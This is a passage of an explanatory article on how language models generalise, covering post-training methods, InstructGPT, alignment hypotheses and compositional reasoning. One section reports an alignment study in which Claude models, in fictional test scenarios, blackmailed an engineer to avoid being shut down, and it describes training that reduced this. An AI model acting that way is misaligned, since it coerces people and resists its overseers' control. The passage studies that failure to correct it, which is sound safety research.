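# How far language models generalise: training on each task versus agents that search and plan

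## What it means for a language model to generalise, and the two proposed routes

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are neural networks that produce text by predicting what comes next. A model generalises when it handles situations that differ from those in its training. How far models can do this is an open question, because after training them on a large share of the public internet, companies train them further on instructions, people's preferences and thousands of particular tasks. One explanation for this further training is that broad skill comes from practising every task that matters. Another view is that this practice is a stopgap, and that an agent able to search, plan and test its own ideas would work out unfamiliar tasks without it.

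### Prediction, weights and context

Text enters a model as tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every position the model gives a probability to each token in its vocabulary. Training then adjusts the weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's output, so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. In symbols, training lowers the sum of

−log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

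over all positions t, where x_t is the token at position t. A model that gave the right token a probability of 1 every time would score zero. To write, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and predicts again, as Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, explains for engineers.

A language model can draw on information in its weights and in its context. The weights store what the model learned in training, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. The context consists of the user's request, any documents supplied with it, and whatever the model has written so far. Türkoğlu describes an experiment that separates the two. Researchers gave a model an index of Wikipedia as it stood in 2016 and asked it to name world leaders. It was right 70 per cent of the time about the leaders of 2016 and 4 per cent of the time about those of 2018. Swapping the index changed the answers without any retraining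 of the part of the model that wrote them.

A prompt can contain worked examples of a task as well as facts. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, answered 64.3 per cent of the questions in a general-knowledge test when it saw only the question, and 71.2 per cent when the prompt began with such examples. This is called in-context learning, and it does not change the model's weights. It is less clear whether it is learning in the ordinary sense. OpenAI left open whether the examples taught the model an unfamiliar task or helped it recognise one it had already met in training, and better scores alone are consistent with either explanation.

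### The usual order of training

Pre-training is the next-token prediction just described, done on a very large body of text. It produces a base model, which can continue almost any passage plausibly but may follow a question with more questions instead of answering it. All later training is called post-training.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The model still predicts tokens, but now it trains on requests paired with good answers written by people or another model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to post-training, describes the purpose of this stage as getting answers into "the right shape".

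In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own answers and is rewarded for those that score well on a reward model, a second network trained on people's preferences. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published recipe for post-training, uses RLHF to improve the quality of answers to open-ended tasks, where no program can check whether an answer is right.

When a program can check whether an answer is right, developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes RLVR as replacing the learned reward model with an automatic verifier. A verifier is anything that judges whether a candidate answer is right, such as a test suite for software or a script that compares a sum with the known result. In their usual forms, RLVR and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) both train the model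 on outputs it produced itself, which is called on-policy training.

Karpathy (2025) writes in *2025 LLM Year in Review* that pre-training, SFT and RLHF were the standard sequence at every laboratory at the start of 2025, and that RLVR became a major additional stage during the year. Not every model goes through all these stages. According to *What Broke & Why*, work on agents and checkable reasoning often skips preference training. DeepSeek skipped SFT when it trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and the model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition still rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training.

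Training compute has also shifted from pre-training towards post-training. A petaflop/s-day is the computation done in one day at a million billion operations a second. OpenAI used 3,640 of these to pre-train GPT-3. Turning it into InstructGPT, the instruction-following version of 2022, took 4.9 for SFT and 60 for reinforcement learning, together less than 2 per cent of the pre-training figure. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), wrote that in 2025 RLVR used up compute that laboratories had meant for pre-training, so models stayed about the same size while their reinforcement-learning runs grew much longer. According to Vedder's *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, by 2026 most training compute was used in reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises a task and is scored on it.

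Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning can add to a base model. *What Broke & Why* gives the pessimistic view, calling it "a sculptor, not a source" because it reshapes attempts the model already makes and cannot reinforce one the model never makes. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this on a deliberately small task. They rewarded several models for producing the exact film quotation about life and a box of chocolates, with no reward for partial matches. A model that already produced the quotation about 3.5 per cent of the time learned it after about 40 training steps without progress. A smaller model that started at about 0.5 per cent never learned it.

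With partial credit, the reward rose as fewer edits separated the output from the target. Training could then instil behaviour that the base model had almost no chance of producing. Clay and colleagues concluded that the limit comes from all-or-nothing rewards, not from reinforcement learning as such. That seems right, but someone has to define the partial credit. For a competition mathematics problem, the team built its reward around five components of the correct solution, which it knew beforehand. That is possible for a single problem, but the components of a solution aren't known for a task that nobody has solved.

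### Three things that "generalise" can mean

Suppose a model is trained on ten thousand monthly expense sheets to fill in totals and flag entries that do not add up. If it correctly handles next month's sheet, which has new figures and a column out of place, it has done well on a new example of a trained task. Developers check for this by keeping some sheets out of training and testing the model on them.

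A user might then ask the same model which items on a warehouse's stock list will run out before the next delivery. The model has not been trained on stock forecasts, but it has used the necessary formulas and look-ups before, so this is a new task of a familiar kind. If training on expense sheets raised the model's score on this task, that improvement is transfer.

The firm also plans its shifts in a spreadsheet whose rules are written in a private notation, and the colleague who invented it has left. A capable new employee could spend an afternoon changing rules and watching what moved, and would mostly understand the spreadsheet by evening. This is an example of learning an unfamiliar task quickly. You can't tell much about this ability from a test score at the end of the day unless you also know how many attempts and hints the learner had, and how much they knew at the start.

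*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) makes similar distinctions. Local generalisation is the ability to handle new cases from a known distribution, given plenty of examples. Broad generalisation covers a whole category of tasks, including situations the system's makers did not foresee. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything met before. Chollet judged that even the most advanced systems of 2019 arguably lacked broad generalisation, and knew of extreme generalisation only in living things.

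Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, after accounting for its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks differ from that experience. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks neither could know in advance, the one that ends up better at them is more intelligent. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer with unlimited training data or unlimited built-in knowledge can produce as much skill as a task requires. Chollet's standard example is chess. People are not born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using abilities that would also help with other tasks, whereas a chess program's skill may come entirely from its programmers.

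For the same reason, Chollet asked that test tasks be new to the developers as well as to the system. Otherwise the developers can study the kind of problem that will come up and build the answer, or a lot of practice, into the system beforehand. Widening a benchmark from one published task to fifty does not help much, because the developers can prepare for all fifty.

Chollet's definition is hard to apply to language models. Their training text includes a large part of the web, so nobody can say how much relevant experience they have had. Even the firm's private notation may resemble something in an old programming forum. Chollet also built a set of visual puzzles to go with the definition, now the ARC-AGI benchmarks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that these tests may end up measuring aptitude for that class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.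 Chollet never claimed that the definition was the only correct one. Its most useful point, that a score means little unless one knows how much practice preceded it, holds despite both problems.

### Training on every task, or working tasks out

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives a careful early statement of the idea of covering tasks one by one. Drexler argued against the assumption that advanced AI would take the form of a single mind-like agent. The alternative was "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems, each with a bounded job such as translation or engineering design, would together amount to general intelligence. Drexler pictured the space of possible tasks as a floor and the services as tiles. Versatile services are large tiles, narrow ones are small tiles, and the gaps are services that do not yet exist.

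When a request falls into a gap, a slower and more expensive service trains a new tile to fill it, so developers need not foresee every task. If existing methods are not enough, research systems can develop new ones. Learning happens during development, so a finished translator need not learn while it translates. Developers can therefore test it as a stable product before release, and they can pool the experience of many copies, as makers of self-driving cars do. Each new tile still requires data and computing power the first time someone needs it. Drexler also expected different jobs to need different networks, because at the time separate networks recognised faces and played Go. One language model now does many of those jobs, which makes the tiles larger, but it is still unclear whether each tile needs its own training.

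Ngo (2020) named the two approaches in *AGI safety from first principles*. In a task-based approach, developers train a system specifically for each task they want it to do. In a generalisation-based approach, the system takes on new tasks with little or no task-specific training, drawing on what it learned elsewhere. Task-based training looks best where a system can practise many times and results are easy to check, as with expense sheets, since a model can attempt ten thousand of them overnight. Generalisation has a clear appeal for work such as company mergers, which can't be rehearsed at that scale.

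Agents are now the main hope for unfamiliar tasks. An agent is a model that acts over many steps, observing the results and deciding what to do next. It works inside a harness, the software that controls what the model sees, remembers and can do, without changing its weights. A harness might let the model open the shift-planning sheet, edit a rule, read the error message and keep notes. Search means generating many candidate answers or courses of action at run time and keeping the best, which requires a way to identify it. An agent working with the private notation could guess what a symbol does, change the symbol, look at the result, and drop the guess if the shifts come out wrong.

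Supporters of either approach can cite *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by a leading reinforcement learning researcher. Sutton argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use growing computing power have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, a program using massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Some twenty years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with learning from self-play. Statistical learning also prevailed in speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton concludes that search and learning are the methods that seem to scale without limit, and does not rank one above the other.

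The end of Sutton's essay leans towards the agent route, saying that we should want agents "that can discover like we can". A catalogue of practice tasks, each written by a person who knows the job, begins to look like the built-in knowledge he warned about, moved from the program into the training data. But one could answer that the tasks only set the problems, and that the model finds its own solutions by learning at scale, as the essay recommends. This answer is stronger if machines can write the tasks too.

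The two approaches overlap because a model can learn to search by training on tasks. Karpathy, quoted by Willison, explains that models trained against checkable rewards develop habits such as breaking a problem into intermediate steps and going back over their work. In Vedder's description, the model writes before it answers, can search through possibilities in that text, and is scored only on the outcome. Writing this text takes more computation at run time. On one collection of competition problems, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 8,793 tokens of reasoning on average and solved 61.8 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens and solved 24.7 per cent. The two models differ in much besides the length of their reasoning, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of search.

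Training can also happen at run time. In test-time training, a system updates its weights on a particular problem before answering it. This is task-specific training for a single problem, but developers don't have to anticipate that problem. Drexler's gap-filling services are a slower version of the same process.

The remaining difference between the two routes is who does the work when a new task appears. If every odd spreadsheet needs another training environment, developers must do more work for each new task. If the system can manage with its existing weights, a harness and some hours of trial and error, it uses more computing time instead. The result alone does not show which of these happened. A model that reads the shift planner correctly may have met the notation in training, tried two hundred interpretations against a checker, or carried something over from ordinary spreadsheets.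 Explaining any such success therefore requires knowing what the developers trained the model on, what the system searched for at run time, and what carried over to tasks outside the training.

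## From GPT-3 to InstructGPT: why a text predictor needed further training

To make a language model useful in 2018, developers usually pre-trained it on general text, then trained a separate copy on labelled examples of each task, such as answering questions about a passage. OpenAI's first GPT, which had about 100 million parameters (another name for weights), worked this way. It was simpler than earlier systems, which needed a different network design as well as different data for each task.

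*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gave several reasons to stop training models separately on each task. Each new task required thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. A large model trained on such a narrow set could learn accidental patterns in the examples and then do badly on anything else. People, by contrast, can usually do a new task after a sentence of instruction or a couple of demonstrations.

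OpenAI tested GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, without training it on the individual tasks. Testers described each task in the prompt and gave no worked examples (zero-shot), one (one-shot), or as many as would fit (few-shot), typically 10 to 100. Few-shot scores sometimes matched those of models fine-tuned for the task, though GPT-3 struggled to judge whether one statement follows from another. Larger models also tended to benefit more from examples. GPT-3 was often much weaker when given only an instruction, which was a problem because most people type prompts that way.

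Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, addressed that weakness by training on instructions. They took a Google base model of 137 billion parameters and 62 existing datasets, and wrote ten templates for each dataset that put its task into ordinary words. For example, a translation pair became a request to translate a sentence into French. They sorted the datasets into twelve types of task and tested each type on a version of the resulting model, FLAN, that had not trained on any dataset of that type. The gains they report therefore show transfer to types of task the model had not trained on. FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets.

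Some follow-up experiments support the idea of covering many tasks. Scores on the held-out task types rose as the team added more types to the training, and had not levelled off at seven. But the instructions also mattered. Scores on unseen tasks were substantially lower when the team removed the instructions from the training data or replaced them with only the dataset's name. So FLAN had learned something about reading instructions, in addition to anything it learned about the tasks. Models of 8 billion parameters or fewer got worse at unseen tasks after the same training, perhaps because learning the training tasks used up their capacity. FLAN also beat its base model on only three of seven commonsense and pronoun tasks. Most of these were already phrased as finishing a sentence, so the instructions were redundant.

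### Why a base model may not answer

In January 2022 OpenAI replaced GPT-3 as the default model for its customers with InstructGPT, a version trained on instructions and human preferences. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced the change. A sample prompt from OpenAI shows the problem it was meant to fix. The prompt was to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 responded with four similar requests, for explanations of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution, while InstructGPT started telling the story of the landing.

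GPT-3's output is a reasonable prediction. The prompt could come from a list of exercises, where the next line would be another exercise. Next-token training rewards predicting the text that is likely to follow, which may not be the answer the user hoped for.

GPT-3 had at least some ability to answer users' questions, but it was hard to get it to do so reliably. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, gives an example in which a user asks what a list does in a short piece of code. GPT-3 turned the question into a multiple-choice test with four options. On repeated attempts, though, it answered the question about half the time.

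### InstructGPT's three steps

OpenAI began by hiring about 40 contractors to write good answers to some 13,000 prompts. The contractors also wrote most of the prompts, because customers of the original GPT-3 seldom phrased their requests as instructions. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers, a standard method called supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

The second step replaced writing with judging. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers that the models had produced. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a network of 6 billion parameters that reads a prompt and an answer and gives a single number. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so nine answers yield 36 comparisons. Training lowered this loss:

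loss(θ) = −[2 / K(K−1)] · E[ log σ( r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l) ) ]

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the answer in a pair that the contractor ranked higher, and y_l is the one ranked lower. The reward model's score for an answer is r_θ(x, y), where θ stands for the model's weights, and E is an average over the contractors' comparisons. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Applied to the score of y_w minus the score of y_l, it gives the predicted probability that a person will prefer y_w. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If y_w scores 2 points higher than y_l, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is only 0.13, but if it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The fraction in front keeps a prompt with many ranked answers from counting for more than one with few. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so OpenAI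 shifted the scores afterwards to give the contractors' own demonstrations an average of zero.

In the third step the model practised. It received about 31,000 customer prompts, with no human answers attached, wrote its own answers, and got the reward model's score for each. This is on-policy training, and OpenAI used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO to adjust the weights so as to raise the following quantity:

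objective(φ) = E[ r_θ(x, y) − β log( π_φ(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ log π_φ(z) ]

Here φ stands for the weights of the model in training, π_φ(y | x) is the probability that this model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_SFT(y | x) is the same probability for the starting model, which came from the first step. The first average is taken over customer prompts and the answers the model in training writes to them. Its first term is the reward, and its second is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, scaled by β, which OpenAI set at 0.02. If an answer has become a thousand times more likely than it was at the start, the logarithm is 6.9 and the penalty is about 0.14.

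The penalty is there because the reward model predicts the contractors' preferences imperfectly. Without it, training can produce answers that score well but that no person would like. OpenAI tried several values of β, and contractors gave poor ratings both to a model trained with no penalty and to one trained with a penalty a hundred times larger than usual.

In the last term, z is a passage from GPT-3's original pre-training text, and γ (27.8) sets the weight given to predicting it. The model therefore kept training on text prediction while it learned the new task.

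### What improved and what got worse

On prompts from customers whose data OpenAI had kept out of training, the contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the full-sized InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons, and in 71 per cent when GPT-3 was given a carefully chosen prompt with examples. A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, which suggests that the model had not just learned the tastes of the 40 contractors who produced it.

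OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 on nearly a million examples from FLAN's datasets. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, the result did slightly worse than the model fine-tuned only on the 13,000 demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues point out that academic datasets favour tasks a program can mark, such as classification and question answering. Those two made up about 18 per cent of what customers asked for, while writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent. FLAN's 62 datasets covered a wide range of tasks, but many were not the ones customers wanted done.

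InstructGPT could also follow some kinds of request that were rare in its training data. More than 96 per cent of that data was in English, yet when asked in French for a story, InstructGPT could write one, while GPT-3 again produced more story prompts. InstructGPT sometimes answered in English, however. Ouyang and colleagues picked these examples by hand and did not measure how often such responses occur.

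Reinforcement learning on customers' prompts lowered GPT-3's scores on several public benchmarks, a drop OpenAI called an alignment tax. Mixing in pre-training text, the γ term, recovered most of the loss. The figures below are for the 175-billion-parameter models with examples in the prompt.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | After reinforcement learning | With pre-training text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
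| SQuAD v2 (questions on a passage, F1) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (arithmetic on a passage, F1) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing what happens next, % right) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

With no examples in the prompt, the decline in DROP scores was larger and persisted in the finished InstructGPT, which scored 15.2 compared with GPT-3's 27.5. Strengthening the penalty for drifting did not help, even at a hundred times the usual β. Training on some tasks can evidently reduce a model's skill at others, unless developers take steps to preserve it.

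### How much ability was already there

OpenAI suggested that its procedure "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out by prompting. One reason it gave was that the further training used too little computing power and data, compared with pre-training, to teach the model much that was new.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, turned the suggestion into a general claim, the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough for the later training. The team trained a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta on 1,000 examples, 750 of them from online forums and how-to pages, without reinforcement learning. On 300 test prompts, people judged its answers equal to or better than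 GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases, and those of an OpenAI model trained with human feedback in 65 per cent. It also beat a model trained on 52 times as many examples.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, went further and did no training. They first had a chat model from Meta's Llama 2 family write answers, and checked which token its base model would have chosen at each position. The base model's first choice was the same token in 77.7 per cent of positions, and the chat model's token was among its top three in 92.2 per cent. The differences were mostly in words such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot", which set the tone of an answer or begin a refusal. The team then wrote a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, called URIAL, with a general description of a good assistant and three worked examples in that style. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the resulting answers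 from 1 to 5. With this prompt, the base model Mistral-7B averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for its makers' fine-tuned version. The smaller Llama 2 base model, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 4.33 with the prompt, slightly below its chat version's 4.47.

The token count is weaker evidence than it looks. At every position the base model was given the question and everything the chat model had written so far, so it never had to write an answer on its own. A few tokens can also determine the rest of a reply. Whether a hundred-token reply opens with "cannot" is a choice of one token, but it determines whether the user gets any help. The URIAL prompt is better evidence, because the base model wrote the whole answer itself. But Lin and colleagues said that training might still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents.

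Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems with worked solutions. On a test of similar problems, the LIMA-trained copy got 14.7 per cent right and the mathematics-trained copy 46.5 per cent. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two sets of answers using LIMA's own judging instructions, it preferred the LIMA-trained copy 84.4 per cent of the time and the mathematics-trained copy 0.24 per cent. A pleasant chat style had hidden a large difference in accuracy, which casts some doubt on the earlier results that relied on preferences alone.

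The same team sorted the models' mistakes by type and found that format errors had mostly disappeared after 100 training examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples grew into the thousands. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also accepts that much of the change after pre-training is a matter of style, but doubts that this is true of reasoning. Neither result proves that the added skill was new, since training may only have made rare correct solutions more frequent. The copy trained on mathematics was also tested on the same kind of problem, so its gain is not transfer.

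All of these experiments date from when post-training used little computing power. It now takes up so much of the total that OpenAI's argument from quantity no longer holds. There is a separate dispute over whether rewards checked by a program can add skills that the base model lacked, and LIMA's results from 1,000 examples can't settle it. Preference training has also changed. *InstructionCP* (2024) lists several methods that don't need a separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimisation (2023), still assumes that the difference in reward between two answers predicts which one a person will prefer, but it trains the language model directly on the pairs.

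Only a narrower version of the hypothesis survives, which is that a capable base model needs very little further training, or none, to answer politely and in the expected format. This does not imply that the same small amount of training would make it good at mathematics.

### Whether good conduct carries over

Developers also use post-training to shape how a model behaves, for instance whether it deceives people or resists being switched off. They can't list in advance all the situations in which a model might do harm, so they depend on the training generalising to situations it didn't cover.

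Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied a case at Anthropic where training in good behaviour had not generalised to a new setting. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The team traced this mainly to the fact that nearly all of the models' training in good behaviour had consisted of chats, whereas in the tests the model acted as an agent with access to tools such as email. The team thinks the model fell back on what it had absorbed in pre-training, including science fiction about rogue machines. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

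The team generated thousands of scenarios resembling the test, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted the temptation to misbehave, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on those. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. It fell to about 3 per cent when the transcripts also showed the model explaining its ethical reasons, and to about 1 per cent with nearly three times as much of this data. But training on test-like scenarios brought no comparable improvement on separate automated audits, which covered other kinds of misconduct. Chollet's complaint about skill that developers produce through practice applies to good behaviour too. Anthropic had also used such scenarios to train Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

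A different dataset, made up of conversations about ethical dilemmas, did better. A user facing a dilemma asks for advice, and the model gives a careful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. The model itself faces no temptation and uses no tools. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations matched the result that had taken 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The model trained on them also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on the audits.

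To make the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. When the team left out that step, misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent, so conversations about ethics were not enough by themselves, and the quality of the answers explains much of the effect. The two datasets differed in both topic and answer quality, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that distance from the test caused the effect, or that principles generalise and examples don't.

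Training on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well also helped. In one experiment it cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety chats produced a small but significant gain, even though the model didn't need them. Most of these experiments used mid-sized and small Claude models, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why the methods work.

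Kutasov and colleagues also warn that training on the test scenarios can do harm, because it removes a warning sign but little of the misconduct behind it. A good score on those scenarios is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere. Even the separate audits cover a limited set of failures, and the team can't rule out situations in which Claude would still take harmful action on its own initiative.

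## Familiar skills in unfamiliar combinations: where models fail and whether decomposition helps

Anthropic's training on test-like scenarios improved Claude's conduct mostly in those scenarios. Ordinary skills can be just as narrow, so a model may do a task well in the form common in its training text but badly in a rarer form that needs the same skill. Some researchers think the remedy is to split an unfamiliar task into parts that each look familiar, and they have built software that lets a model do the splitting itself.

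### Rare rules and rare answers

In base nine the digits run from 0 to 8, so 27 + 62 is 100, rather than 89 as in base ten. Anyone who understands carrying can work this out, but the web contains few sums in base nine. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, altered a rule in each of 11 tasks to separate understanding from memory. For example, lists in a Python program started at one instead of zero, knights and bishops swapped starting squares in chess, and guitars had retuned strings. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and models from Anthropic and Google did worse on the altered versions, often by a wide margin, though they usually beat guessing. GPT-4 hardly ever got a two-digit sum wrong in base ten, but made many mistakes in base nine.

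The team also checked that the models had understood the new rule, for instance by asking which number comes next in the new base. Models often passed these checks but still failed the task. They did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. The method is the same in all four, so the difference is hard to explain unless exposure matters. People also slow down when a rule changes, as Wu and colleagues acknowledged, but someone who can carry in base 10 will get base 9 right given enough time.

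In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) kept the procedure the same and varied how probable the answer was. In one test, GPT-4 had to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted the same number of places along the alphabet. It got 51 per cent right when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. A model trained to predict text leans towards probable text, so it is more accurate when the right answer is probable.

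Those figures are for models from 2023. In 2024 the same team tested OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering. It decoded 92 per cent of the most likely messages and 47 per cent of the least likely, much better than the earlier models on both, but still with a large gap. A current model with access to Python can avoid the problem by running the decoding, or the base-nine sum, as code.

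The general weakness has persisted since these examples. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) write in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* that two prompts that differ only in wording can still lead to very different outputs. They cite OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 as an example of superhuman work, but they also call models unreliable at solving new problems by combining familiar ones.

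### Apple's puzzles and the replies

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave reasoning models four puzzles that can grow in size while their rules stay the same. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 discs need 31 moves and 10 need 1,023. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini solved the small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Near that size they began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of their token allowance left. Putting the solving method in the prompt made little difference.

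Familiarity seemed to matter here as well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. The Apple team suggested that river-crossing puzzles of that size are rare on the web.

Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat for three have no solution, yet Apple had marked models wrong for failing to solve them. He also objected that Apple made models list every move, and the full list can be longer than the models' maximum output. When he asked instead for a program that prints the moves for the 15-disc Tower of Hanoi, models could write one. Lawsen wrote the reply partly as a joke, with Claude as co-author, and later admitted to mistakes in it, but he was right that the larger river-crossing puzzles can't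 be solved.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran both puzzles. When the test included only solvable river crossings, models handled more than 100 pairs. But they had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight discs, even when they worked in stages so that the length of the answer was not the obstacle.

A model's score can fall to zero on longer puzzles even if it still has the method, because small errors build up. If it gets each move right 99 per cent of the time, it will finish 31 moves without an error in about 73 per cent of attempts, but 1,023 moves in only about one attempt in 29,000. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) tackled this problem by giving each move to separate calls of a small OpenAI model and choosing the move by a vote among the calls. Each call received little more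 than the current position and the strategy. The system solved a 20-disc tower, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. But the team, not the model, supplied the strategy and divided the task into single moves.

### Two known operations in a new order

Compositional generalisation is the ability to solve new problems by combining skills one already has. Suppose a model has learned operation A, which reverses a word, and operation B, which moves the first letter to the end. It turns "stop" into "pots" with A and into "tops" with B, but it has never trained on A followed by B, which should give "otsp". B followed by A gives "spot", so the model must also apply the operations in the right order. Ten operations allow 100,000 different chains of five, so developers can't train a model on every combination.

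Writing down the intermediate result helps the model. Once it has written "pots", the second step is an ordinary case of B. A model that has to answer immediately must do both steps inside the network. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, found that models trained only on questions and final answers were nearly perfect on the kinds of task in their training but did far worse on new compound tasks, even after more than ten million examples. Training on written reasoning with finer steps helped.

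Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues, in *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms* (2024), measured how much data a model needs to learn a combination of skills it already has. They trained small models with Meta's LLaMA architecture from scratch on four artificial tasks and their sub-tasks. In one task, the input is a jumbled row of words, and the last two letters of each word match the first two of another. The model has to follow these matches from word to word and output the neighbour of each word it lands on. The sub-tasks included copying a row, copying it backwards and following the matches without outputting neighbours.

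The 150-million-parameter model needed about a million examples to learn the full task, roughly ten times as many as all the sub-tasks together. If it had reused the sub-tasks, it should have needed few extra examples. Including the sub-tasks in its training made little difference to how fast it learned the full task. On the other three tasks, the full task also took more data than its sub-tasks combined. A simple search program given the sub-tasks as ready-made building blocks learned the hopping task from a single example.

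Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found more hopeful results, mostly with plain neural networks rather than language models. They built families of tasks by combining modules, trained networks on some combinations and tested them on others. Performance on the held-out combinations improved with more training tasks and larger networks, and the number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. They also proved that a network can approximate such a family using a number of neurons proportional to the number of modules, whereas memorising every combination would take exponentially many.

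Their result requires that every module appear somewhere in training and that no group of modules appear only in isolation from the rest. This condition largely reconciles the two papers. Thomm and colleagues taught the parts separately and found that this barely helped with one combination, while Redhardt and colleagues trained on many combinations and found that the networks could then handle others they hadn't been trained on. Practising A and B separately seems to prepare a model poorly for A followed by B, but practising many other pairs may prepare it well. Both teams worked with small networks on artificial tasks, so neither result shows how far a large pre-trained model can go. Reinforcement learning may be another way to teach composition.

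### Letting a program do the combining

An alternative is to leave the combining to ordinary code. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, built a harness for inputs too long or too dense for a model to handle in one reading. A Recursive Language Model (RLM) stores the input as a variable in a Python session, where the usual approach puts all of it in the model's context. The top-level model, called the root, receives only facts about the input, such as its length and opening words. The root then writes code to inspect the input, cut it up and send pieces to other language model calls. The answers come back as variables, which the code can count, sort or join. The root receives a shortened version of anything the code prints and finishes by putting its answer in a variable.

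The calls happen inside the code, which matters because a three-line loop can make thousands of them, while an agent that has to write out each request in words might manage a dozen.

In one test, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab applied the method to a list of 6,374 general-knowledge questions, about 618,000 characters long. Each question belonged to one of six categories based on its answer, such as a person, a place or a number, but the list did not give the categories. The task was to say whether the category "human being" was more or less common than "entity".

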